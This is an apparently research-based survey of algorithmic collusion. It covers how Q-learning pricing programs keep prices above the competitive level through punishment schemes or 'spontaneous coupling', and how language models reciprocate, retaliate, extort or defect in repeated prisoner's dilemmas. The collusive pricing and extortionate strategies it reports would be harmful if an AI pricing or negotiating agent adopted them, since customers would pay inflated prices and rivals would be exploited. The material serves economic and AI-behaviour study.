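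When demand also varies, a firm may sell little even if no rival has cheated. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms can still collude then by starting a temporary price war whenever the market price is unexpectedly low. Some of these wars start when nobody has cheated, but without them cheating would be profitable. Ye reports that Calvano and his co-authors found in 2021 that Q-learners reach very similar strategies when they choose quantities and cannot observe each other's choices. A noisy signal can therefore replace posted prices, though some punishments will be mistaken.

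The programs do worse if only one of them has information about the state of demand. In Ye's market, the uninformed program responds to the other's low prices during strong demand as if they were cheating. The resulting price wars spread to both levels of demand and leave prices low.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) restricted each program further, letting it see only its own last price. Profits were still well above the competitive level in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs. Profits also barely changed when the programs met an unfamiliar rival.

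Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, but it isn't collusion in the strict sense, because a price cut goes unpunished. Once learning has stopped, each program's prices depend only on its own earlier prices, so the rival can't affect them. This is also why a new rival makes so little difference. When learning continued, the programs earned less than they did with their rules frozen, perhaps because they were starting to learn that undercutting is profitable.

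### Two million rounds against one rival

The main objection to these experiments is that no firm could train a program this way in a real market. Eschenbaum and colleagues used a version of the market from Calvano and colleagues, and learning took more than two million rounds on average. That would take almost four years at one price per minute and about 5,500 years at one price per day. Meanwhile, the firm would lose money by setting random prices. Firms would presumably train their programs in simulations, where they cannot practise against their actual rivals.

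Eschenbaum and colleagues paired programs that had learned in separate but identical markets. With the programs' rules frozen, profits fell to about the competitive level and did not recover. If the new rival also had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72 per cent on average. Each original pair had developed its own way of responding to past prices. Two pairs might settle on the same high price but punish deviations differently. A program from one pair would then respond wrongly when a program from the other cut its price or tried to restore the high price, so their shared record of prices would be of little use.

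When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs, the profit gain similarly fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. But the programs kept learning, and most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw profits recover with further learning, although they consider this learning too slow for real markets. Programs can do harm before they finish learning, however. In Calvano and colleagues' main version, profits started to rise above the competitive level long before the programs' rules had settled. Faster learning methods also exist, and language-model sellers are already trained when they enter the market.

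Simpler rules may transfer better to new partners. According to Normann and colleagues, their frozen win-stay-lose-shift program can keep prices high with a copy of itself and with other learning programs. With only a few prices and a punishment that lasts one round, a new partner has little to misread. Competing firms may also buy their software from the same supplier, and their programs would then interpret past prices the same way from the start.

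The program worked less well with people. Normann and colleagues told participants that it could raise profits and let them decide whether to use it. Between 45 and 86 per cent did, depending on the round of the experiment and on whether they could overrule it. But some participants undercut the program's prices or overrode its recommendations, and fewer used it over time. By the last of five repeated games, prices were lower than in a group that had no program.

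Evidence from actual markets is harder to interpret. Ye cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose significantly after pricing software became widespread. Petrol stations post their prices publicly, so the software could well be reacting to competitors' prices. But we can't tell from higher margins whether the software punishes price cuts, and outsiders can't test this by forcing a station to cut its price.

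## Do pricing algorithms with no state also reach high prices?

Some pricing programs reach high prices without observing past prices. These stateless Q-learners keep one estimate for each price they can charge, instead of one for each price in each state of the market. They have no rule such as "charge 2.50 if the rival undercut", so they seem unable to keep prices high by threatening to punish rivals.

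Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two pricing algorithms with no state in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper firm. Each unit costs 2 to make, and customers pay up to 10. If the firms met only once, they would charge 2.03 or 2.13. The algorithms gave no weight to future profits, so even guaranteed punishment would not have deterred them from cutting prices. Yet across 100 runs, the median price they settled on was 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06.

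Programs with no state do not reach high prices in every setting. Calvano and colleagues' programs stayed close to the competitive level when they could not see past prices. One likely reason their result differs from Asker and colleagues' is how the programs experiment. Calvano and colleagues' programs chose many prices at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds, while Asker and colleagues' programs never chose at random. Instead, they started with estimates above any possible profit, kept trying new prices as experience lowered those estimates, and then stopped searching. Adding random experiments reduced their prices only a little, though over far fewer rounds.

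### How two programs return to a high price together

Take the two shops that each earn 120 if both charge 4 and 75 if both charge 2.50, while a shop that undercuts earns 150 and leaves the other with nothing. Each program now has two estimates, ignores the future and has a learning rate of 0.1. After each round, the estimate for the price it charged moves a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned, and the other estimate stays the same. Suppose both shops have been charging 4, and A's program tries 2.50 at random in round 1:

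| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates for 4 and 2.50 | B's estimates for 4 and 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 120 and 118 | 120 and 90 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4 | 120 and 121.2 | 108 and 90 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4 | 120 and 124.1 | 97.2 and 90 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 4 | 120 and 126.7 | 87.5 and 90 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 120 and 121.5 | 87.5 and 88.5 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 120 and 116.9 | 87.5 and 87.2 |
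| 6 | 4 | 4 | 120 and 116.9 | 90.7 and 87.2 |

Undercutting pays until B stops charging 4. After that, 2.50 earns only 75, and both programs' estimates for it fall. A price of 4 would now earn nothing, but neither program charges it, so neither updates its estimate for it. A's estimate for 4 is still 120, from when B also charged 4. Both programs then return to 4 in the same round, so 4 earns well again.

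Other starting values can leave both shops at 2.50. For example, if B's estimate for 4 had dropped below 75, B would have had no reason to go back to 4.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between the programs *spontaneous coupling*. The programs' estimates move together because each shop's profit depends on both prices, even though the programs don't communicate or watch each other. When both charge a high price, that price looks attractive to them as long as they are slow to learn what undercutting earns.

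Coupling depends on each program learning only about the price it charged. A program that also calculated what a price of 4 would have earned in round 4 would have lowered its estimate for that price immediately. When Asker and colleagues had their programs calculate the profit from every possible price, all 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. This calculation requires information about demand and the rival's latest price. In this market, more information about the rival led the programs to compete harder.

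### The record inside the estimates

B's program doesn't take past prices as input, but its past earnings still affect what it charges. It charges 2.50 in round 4 because a price of 4 earned nothing in the previous three rounds. "Stateless" describes only the input to its pricing rule, which is the same every round. The learner still carries its estimates from one round to the next.

If the program ignores the future, its estimate for each price is a weighted average of the starting value and the profits earned at that price, with the starting value counting for less after each try. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latest profit counts for 10 per cent, the one before for 9 per cent and the one before that for 8.1 per cent. The last seven tries make up about half of the estimate, but they may be very old, because the estimate changes only when the program charges that price. After a thousand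 rounds at 2.50, A's estimate for charging 4 would still be 120, so a record of some fixed number of recent rounds could not replace the estimate.

The estimates are a form of finite-state memory, because a computer stores each one with limited precision. *Learned Collusion* (Compte, 2023) describes Q-learning as an automaton that supplies these estimates and nearly always takes the action with the highest one. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) observes that the estimates hold enough information for two programs to end up cooperating, even if their strategies don't refer to past play.

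This record shows that charging 4 has recently earned B little, but not whether A undercut B or customers stayed at home. The program's reaction is also a poor deterrent, because A earned 600 over the first five rounds, exactly what it would have earned by staying at 4, while B earned only 150. If B's owner switches off learning, the program charges the same price in every round, and A can undercut it forever.

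While learning continues, the reaction can still protect a program from exploitation. In Conjeaud (2026), *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, two firms choose how often their stateless programs experiment. A program that never experiments eventually settles on the competitive price against one that does. It then earns more than the competitive payoff, because its opponent's experiments sometimes favour it. If neither program experiments, both also average more than the competitive payoff. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself more than the competitive payoff by choosing not to experiment, so both earn more than that in every equilibrium. Conjeaud compares the program that never experiments to tit-for-tat, because it allows mutual cooperation but stops cooperating with an opponent that exploits it.

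Learned values do not always produce high profits. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), trading programs that saw only the current market price did not reach stable outcomes above the competitive level, and their results varied from run to run. Different sequences of trades can lead to the same price, so the current price may not reveal what the other trader did.

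A stateless language-model assistant has no such estimates to update between sessions, so it could not drift towards a high price in this way.

### Why the high prices fall, and why it takes so long

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that these high prices cannot last forever if the programs keep experimenting. They study markets in which the cheaper of two firms takes all the customers, and similar games such as auctions and the prisoner's dilemma. If the programs stop experimenting, any price that both firms charge can become permanent. If they continue to experiment but do so very rarely, they spend almost all their time at the competitive price in the long run.

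An experiment by one program can start the move away from a high price, but leaving the most stable competitive state requires both programs to experiment in the same round. If each program experiments in one round out of 1,000, that happens only once in a million rounds.

But the example above began with a single experiment and ended back at 4. Prices rebound like this when the estimates for low prices are too high. A program switches to a low price, earns less than its estimate and abandons that price. Xu and Zhao show that the estimate is then always lower than when the program switched. A's estimate for 2.50, for instance, was 121.2 when A switched to that price and 116.9 when A abandoned it. Prices may cycle, but each cycle removes some of the overestimate, until the programs no longer abandon the competitive price.

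Experiments can also put the excess back if the programs value future profits. Suppose both shops charge 4 with a discount factor of 0.9, so that each program's estimate for 4 is 120/(1 − 0.9) = 1,200. At a price of 1, a shop could earn at most 60 per round, which is worth 600 over time. If the program's estimate for 1 is exactly 600 and it tries this price once, at a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate is

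0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (60 + 0.9 × 1,200) = 681.

The estimate for the price of 1 rises, although that price earned only half as much as 4 did, because the formula includes the profits that the program will make by going back to 4.

Xu and Zhao therefore approximate learning as a random walk, in which each experiment moves the programs one step towards the competitive outcome with probability p or one step away with probability q. Suppose the programs start 20 steps away, which is the furthest they can be. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, they need 180 experiments on average to reach the competitive outcome. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, they need about 99,500.

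A higher discount factor adds steps and makes moves away from competition more likely. In the simulations, the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor, though this time stayed manageable when at least one program never experimented with unprofitable prices. So we can infer little from the theorem about the prices customers would pay in any realistic period, especially if the programs are patient.

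### When cooperation lasts without a record of play

The theorem assumes that programs are roughly as likely to experiment with a terrible-looking action as with one that looks nearly as good as the best. Dolgopolov also considers *logit* experimentation, in which a program is less likely to try an action the worse it looks. He studies the prisoner's dilemma with programs that ignore the future. R and P are again the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector.

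If both programs defect, cooperation takes over only if they happen to try it in the same round, usually several times, until both estimates for cooperation reach P. Each try looks like a loss of P minus the current estimate for cooperation. To leave a well-established state of cooperation, one program has to try defecting, which looks like a loss of R − P. As experiments become rare, the programs end up cooperating if

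2 × [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + … + (P − q_z)] < R − P.

Here z is the number of joint tries needed, and q_l = R + (1 − α)^(l−1) × (S − R) is the estimate for cooperation just before try l. The factor of 2 arises because both programs have to experiment.

Let R = 3, P = 0.5 and S = 0. At a learning rate of 0.05, the programs need four joint tries, which makes the left side 2.26 and the right side 2.5, so they end up cooperating. At 0.04, they need five tries and the left side rises to 2.69, so they end up defecting. If P is 1, as in the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the left side can never be smaller than the right, so no learning rate makes cooperation the only lasting outcome.

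The payoff from defecting against a cooperator doesn't appear in this condition, although it is central to whether grim trigger works. That suggests the programs cooperate for reasons other than deterrence. Remembering more also makes cooperation harder here. With a low learning rate, each estimate depends on many past profits, so one good round of joint cooperation changes it little. Dolgopolov finds that a designer can never do worse by setting the rate to 1, which makes each estimate equal to the last payoff from that action.

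### What happens when the shops change prices at different times?

In the example, A and B return to 4 in the same round. If A had raised its price to 4 alone while B stayed at 2.50, A would have earned nothing, its estimate for 4 would have dropped from 120 to 108, and it would have gone back to 2.50.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested how much the timing of price changes matters. In their simulations, two firms change prices at random times, and when one changes its price, the other does too with probability q. They always move together at q = 1 and practically never at q = 0. Demand and costs are the same as in Calvano and colleagues' market.

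They compared stateless programs with two kinds that take prices as input. One kind uses its own last price and the rival's average price since its own last price change. The other uses its own last price and the rival's current price. A *collusion index* measures the profits of all three in the same way as Calvano and colleagues' profit gain.

Conjeaud and colleagues also looked for reward-punishment schemes in the programs that see prices. They forced price cuts on trained and untrained programs and measured how similar the resulting price paths were, using a method that allows for differences in speed. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the paths, without labels showing which programs had been trained. If the algorithm can separate trained from untrained programs, the trained ones have learned a common way of reacting.

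The stateless programs reached high profits if they changed prices at the same time and rarely experimented. When they changed prices at separate times, their profits fell to about the competitive level. In a test with only two prices, the programs alternated between high and low prices while they changed them at the same time. Once Conjeaud and colleagues had them change prices at separate times, the programs' estimates fell steadily and both charged the low price most of the time.

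Programs that saw the rival's average price also needed to move together. With separate timing, they hardly punished price cuts in the simulations, and their profits were barely higher than those of programs that chose prices at random. This may be because an average can hide a brief price cut. Programs that saw the rival's current price kept very high profits at every q and consistently reacted to cuts in a similar way. With separate timing, the rival's current price usually stays in force for a while after a program responds, much as in a market where firms take turns.

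Separate timing thus removes the high prices that depend on coupling but has little effect on programs that can see and respond to a current price. The evidence on punishment comes from only ten runs per setting, and a common reaction to price cuts doesn't prove that the cuts were unprofitable.

### Is it collusion if nobody punishes?

On the strict view, stateless programs do not collude, because no threat keeps them from undercutting. Conjeaud and colleagues call their high prices "spurious" collusion, a term from later work by Calvano and co-authors. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes these prices to statistical mistakes that programs make because they treat the market as fixed while their rival is also learning. Xu and Zhao, by contrast, call it collusion whenever programs earn more than the competitive payoff. Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling "truly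 tacit collusion" and argue that regulation must account for it.

Customers pay 4 instead of 2.50 whether the high price comes from a punishment threat or from coupling. Hiding past prices can remove a punishment threat, but it has no effect on coupling, because stateless programs never receive those prices as input. These programs retain information about the past only in their learned estimates, so only losing those estimates would erase it.

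Programs that see past prices usually learn in the same way, so both mechanisms may affect their prices. Asker and colleagues let their programs see the most recent prices and had them give some weight to future profits. Prices rose above the competitive level even when the programs could calculate what every price would have earned, but they rose much more when the programs learned only from the price they charged. A comparison with programs that could not see past prices suggested that a significant part of the increase was not due to punishment.

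den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reached a similar conclusion about Calvano and colleagues' algorithm. In a version with only two prices, a substantial share of the high prices did not rest on any equilibrium with a reward-punishment scheme. They also show that prices can fall after a forced cut and then recover even if the programs' strategies are not collusive. That pattern is therefore weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues' other finding, that the most tempting cuts nearly always lost money.

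## Do language models reciprocate when the record of play is in their prompt?

A language model has no price estimates to update between rounds, so researchers who want it to react to earlier rounds usually write those rounds into its prompt. For a prisoner's dilemma, the prompt might read:

> You and another player will play ten rounds. In each round, you both pick J or F at the same time. If you both pick J, you get 3 points each. If you both pick F, you get 1 point each. If only one of you picks F, that player gets 5 points and the other gets 0. In round 1, you both picked J. In round 2, you picked J and the other player picked F. This is round 3. Answer with J or F.

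J means cooperating and F means defecting, though the prompt doesn't use those words. After the model answers, the software adds round 3 to the list and sends the longer prompt for round 4. The model stores nothing between calls, but the prompt contains the full history, so the model has the memory it needs for tit-for-tat, grim trigger or any other history-dependent strategy.

### Does the model use the record?

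A model may also ignore the record of play, and a high rate of cooperation is not enough to tell whether it does. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had two copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play 100 rounds with the record in the prompt, and both cooperated every time. Two tit-for-tat players or two players who always cooperate would have done the same, because these strategies differ only after a defection.

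Researchers therefore measure how often a model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes the cooperation rate after both players cooperated and subtracts the rate after only the other player defected. The difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a model that ignores the last round.

These rates can make a model look as if it reciprocates when only its opponent does. Suppose a model ignores the record, cooperates in rounds 1 to 5 and defects in rounds 6 to 10. A tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate in rounds 1 to 6 and then defect. The model cooperates in four of the six rounds that follow the opponent's cooperation, and in none of the three that follow its defection.

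A scripted opponent that cooperates at random avoids this problem, because its moves don't depend on the model's. Researchers can also compare the model's moves with those that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and other known strategies would have made against the same opponent, and estimate which strategy fits best. A more direct test is to alter the record. If a researcher changes only the F in round 2 of the sample prompt to a J, any change in the model's probability of cooperating comes from that edit. Measuring the change takes many calls for each version, because the model's answers vary at random.

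### Early tests

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four older or weaker models in ten-round games. They submitted the paper in 2023, so the models are now very old. Players earned 8 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. Paired with a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. Paired with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. The two prompts for GPT-4's second move differed only in their record of round 1, so that record evidently caused the different choices.

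This looks like grim trigger. Defecting nine times also earned GPT-4 90 points, whereas forgiving the program would have earned it 72. But GPT-4 didn't defect against the program that always cooperated, even though it could have earned more that way too.

Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, paid in dollars or coins instead of points, and added cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions, but it started to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

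A model can also understand the record without acting on it. In another game, both players did better if they chose the same option, but each gained more from a different one. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it against a program that alternated between the two, so they matched only half the time. It did better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

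In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used longer games and opponents that ignored the record. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, in 100 matches of 100 rounds against each program. The models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

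Fontana and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the prompt, for instance by asking which move a player had made in round 5. The models answered most types of question correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. However, Llama 2 did much worse at counting past moves and adding up points until the researchers wrote the totals into the prompt, even though it could have worked them out from the moves already listed there.

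### How newer models respond

Language models now differ enormously in how they respond to an opponent's last move. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models against scripted opponents, and some of them against each other, mostly in ten-round games with the full record in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, some of the models cooperated at these rates:

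| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 responded to its opponent's last move almost as tit-for-tat would. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected than with those that had just cooperated.

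Affonso likens the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate after a defection, but tit-for-tat also defects after a defection. The two strategies differ when an opponent defects and later cooperates again, and cooperation rates based only on the last move can't distinguish them.

The end of the game also affects the rates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, down from almost 100 per cent in round 1. That drop may have little to do with the approaching end, because its usual responses to an opponent's previous move would produce roughly the same figure if about three fifths of its opponents cooperated in round 9.

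The most capable models played each scripted opponent only once per game, so their rates are imprecise. Behaviour also changes quickly between versions, so the table is a poor guide to later models. Overall cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

The experimental set-up seems to matter just as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated about 90 per cent of the time in Hishiki and colleagues' experiment, without any record of past play. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes how to check for such effects by keeping the game fixed and varying the model's persona, the wording of the rules and the format of the record. Studies can also differ in how they handle unreadable answers. That design counts them as defections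 after one retry, while Gao and Raffo repeated the prompt until they got a valid move.

### Having the record and misusing it

Jung and colleagues matched five small open models with scripted opponents for 30 rounds. "Generous" opponents helped sustain mutual cooperation. "Extortionate" ones cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while keeping the larger share of the gains. On average, three models that reason at length before answering cooperated 49 percentage points less often after an opponent had exploited them than after mutual cooperation. Two ordinary chat models cooperated 7 points more often after exploitation, so on average they did not retaliate.

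The reasoning models had a different problem. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B assumed that the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability and concluded that defecting was always better, which is correct against an opponent without memory. Later in a game, the model estimated this probability from the record but still treated it as fixed, although each of the opponent's moves depended on the model's previous move.

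Jung and colleagues then added to the prompt a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, one of the chat models.

They also ran something close to an altered-record test, inventing a short history and a matching reputation score for the opponent in single-round games. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the chat models 37 points more often. The invented information must have caused this difference, though the score may have mattered more than the list of moves. The chat models could evidently respond to a bad record that came with a score, even though they did not respond properly to defections against themselves.

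*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single games with repeated ones in four social dilemmas, with payoffs rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In single games, the newer models nearly always defected, and the average score was 0.07. When the same players met repeatedly, with the last three rounds in the prompt and an 80 per cent chance of another round, the score rose to 0.59. Because repetition added the prospect of future rounds as well as a record of past ones, the comparison cannot isolate the record's effect.

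The models did worse when they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's history. The score was 0.32 when they saw only the partner's past games, and 0.23 when they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done. In theory, the extra information should help, because it shows whether a defection was a justified punishment. The scores are too imprecise to show that it lowered the score, but there is no sign that the models used it well. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history yet.

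Gao and Raffo found a similar weakness in five small models. They compared the models with people from an earlier experiment, who cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. None of the models showed a drop that large, and two cooperated more when the prompt said that partners would change. But the study was small, and the prompts told the models to act as human decision-makers.

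### Writing the whole strategy in advance

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) had GPT-4o describe a complete strategy in words and then turn it into a program, rather than choose one move at a time. The program keeps track of the game, so the model never has to read a record. A user can also inspect the program before using it, including how it responds to histories that may never occur.

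Willis and colleagues asked language models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. They entered the strategies in tournaments with matches of 1,000 rounds, where each round paid a player 5, 3, 1 or 0 points. The cooperative and neutral strategies earned about 3 points per round with each other. Under the simplest prompt, aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against cooperative ones. They would have earned at least 3 in every round if the cooperative strategies had always cooperated, so the cooperative strategies must have retaliated.

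Against cooperative opponents, a user would do better with a cooperative strategy than with an aggressive one. Against aggressive opponents, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 and cooperative ones 1.55, so a population that starts out aggressive could stay that way. When GPT-4o first had to criticise and revise its strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more, and cooperative strategies became the better choice against both kinds of opponent.

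### Learning to respond to an unknown opponent

Agents can also learn to reciprocate by playing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, without any text. Each network bases its moves on everything that has happened so far in the game, and its weights do not change during play. In half of its training games, it faced another network that was also learning. In the other half, it faced a program whose probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round was chosen at random. It could identify its opponent only from the record of play.

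The networks learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages to find out why. Because the programs varied so much, a network that trained against them learned to infer its opponent's strategy during the game and play the best reply. This made it exploitable. A new network trained against a frozen copy of it learned to make cooperation just attractive enough for the copy to cooperate, while keeping most of the gains. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

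The networks fell into mutual defection if they trained only against each other, or if they received a description of their opponent at the start. A network that has this description doesn't need to learn about its opponent from the record, so the opponent presumably has less influence over it. With one of the two training methods, some pairs of exploiters moved towards cooperation but later returned to defection.

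Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a similar pattern with a record covering many games. In their experiments, an ordinary learner observes only the current game and adjusts its weights between games. A *learning-aware* agent observes the record of all the games so far, including how its opponent's behaviour has changed, and is trained to maximise its total reward over all of them.

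Suppose the two play B copies of each game in parallel, and the ordinary learner updates its weights after each batch. In training, the learning-aware agent's credit for a move is

(1/B) × (its points in the rest of this game) + (1/B) × (its points in all later games, added up over the B copies).

The opponent's update affects how it plays in every copy, so later games in all the copies count. A move that loses a point now can therefore earn credit if it leads the opponent to cooperate later.

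Learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners, much as the exploiters did in Weis and colleagues' experiment. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only if their training had also included ordinary learners. Press and Dyson's result that a longer memory brings no advantage assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same, so it does not apply here.

Neither experiment used language models. Weis and colleagues expect their method to carry over, since language models also train on varied material and adapt to what is in the prompt, but they did not test this.

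### Are the models reciting tit-for-tat?

The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks, so a language model might respond sensibly to a defection just by imitating what it has read. Weis and colleagues' networks learned to respond to an opponent without reading about how to do it, but that doesn't show that language models learn this way.

Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text. GPT-5.2 and two other models often defected in the first round of two less familiar games, even when the games were repeated. One was a three-player public goods game, and the other was a game in which players gain by undercutting each other's price.

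Neutral labels such as J and F or blue and yellow prevent a model from reacting to the word "defect", but it could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Willis and colleagues disguised the game better in one style of prompt, which described a situation such as a negotiation over trade protocols and asked for a strategy before mentioning the prisoner's dilemma. Aggressive strategies written this way earned 2.29 points per round against cooperative ones, so the cooperative ones still retaliated. But GPT-4o may have recognised the dilemma in the story, and it then had to adapt the strategy to the standard game.

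Fontana and colleagues' random opponents are a useful test because tit-for-tat scores worse against them than constant defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting against an opponent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time earns 4.2 points per round, while tit-for-tat earns 2.76. A model that inferred from the record that its moves had no effect on the opponent would defect. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly continued to cooperate with such opponents, although they were prompted to collect as many points as possible. They may have been imitating familiar cooperative play, or training may have made them inclined to cooperate.

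Retaliation deters a cheat whether the model reasoned its way to retaliating or copied the strategy from a textbook. The difference matters more when the situation does not look like the textbook game. For example, a buyer's agent might read "paid for 100, received 80, no refund". Without a payoff table or a list of rounds, a model that has only learned to recognise the prisoner's dilemma might order from the same seller again.

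## Does a longer record make language models cooperate more?

Seeing one past round usually makes a language model cooperate more, but seeing dozens often makes it cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. They varied the *history length* (HL), the number of past rounds in the prompt, from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times.

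Copies of the same model played each other. The prompt told them that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, that the other player would see their choice, and that they should maximise their total payoff in the long run. They had to write out their reasoning before they chose.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a lone defector can get 20. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Cooperating means claiming 5, although a player who claims 4 when the other claims 5 earns 6.

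Grim trigger could sustain cooperation in all four games. The continuation probability was 0.99, and the strategy needs at least 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and about 0.63 in the trust game. The memory-one version also works, so in theory a record of one past round was enough to sustain cooperation.

### The first round and the next seventy-nine

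In the prisoner's dilemma, the first remembered round made an enormous difference. With no record, cooperation ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B to 82 per cent for Mistral 7B. With one round in the prompt, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. The other games were less uniform, as these cooperation rates show (in per cent, by history length):

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
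|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
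| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cases of a "memory curse", in which longer records reduce cooperation. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, most of the drop came between three and ten rounds of visible history, when its cooperation rate fell from 85 to 23 per cent.

They describe the decline in these 18 cases as severe, a word that fits some cases better than others. In eleven, cooperation at 80 rounds was less than half its level at two, but Mistral's rate in the trust game fell by only 3 points. Qwen's collapse in the traveler's dilemma is also milder than it looks, because only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Its average payoff fell from 4.85 to 3.97, so the two copies apparently switched from mostly claiming 5 to mostly claiming 4.

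In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at about 95 per cent or more once the record covered at least two rounds, except that Qwen dipped to 90 per cent in the trust game. Five of the ten were in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players almost always cooperated. A longer record there added more cooperation but hardly any defections, so these runs don't show whether the models would have forgiven a defection.

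### Cooperating with no record at all

Some models cooperated often even when they saw no history. Mistral cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed 66 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Llama 3.3 70B made the cooperative claim of 5 in 96 per cent of its choices in the traveler's dilemma. When Liu and colleagues told the models to answer without written reasoning, all seven cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma without seeing any history.

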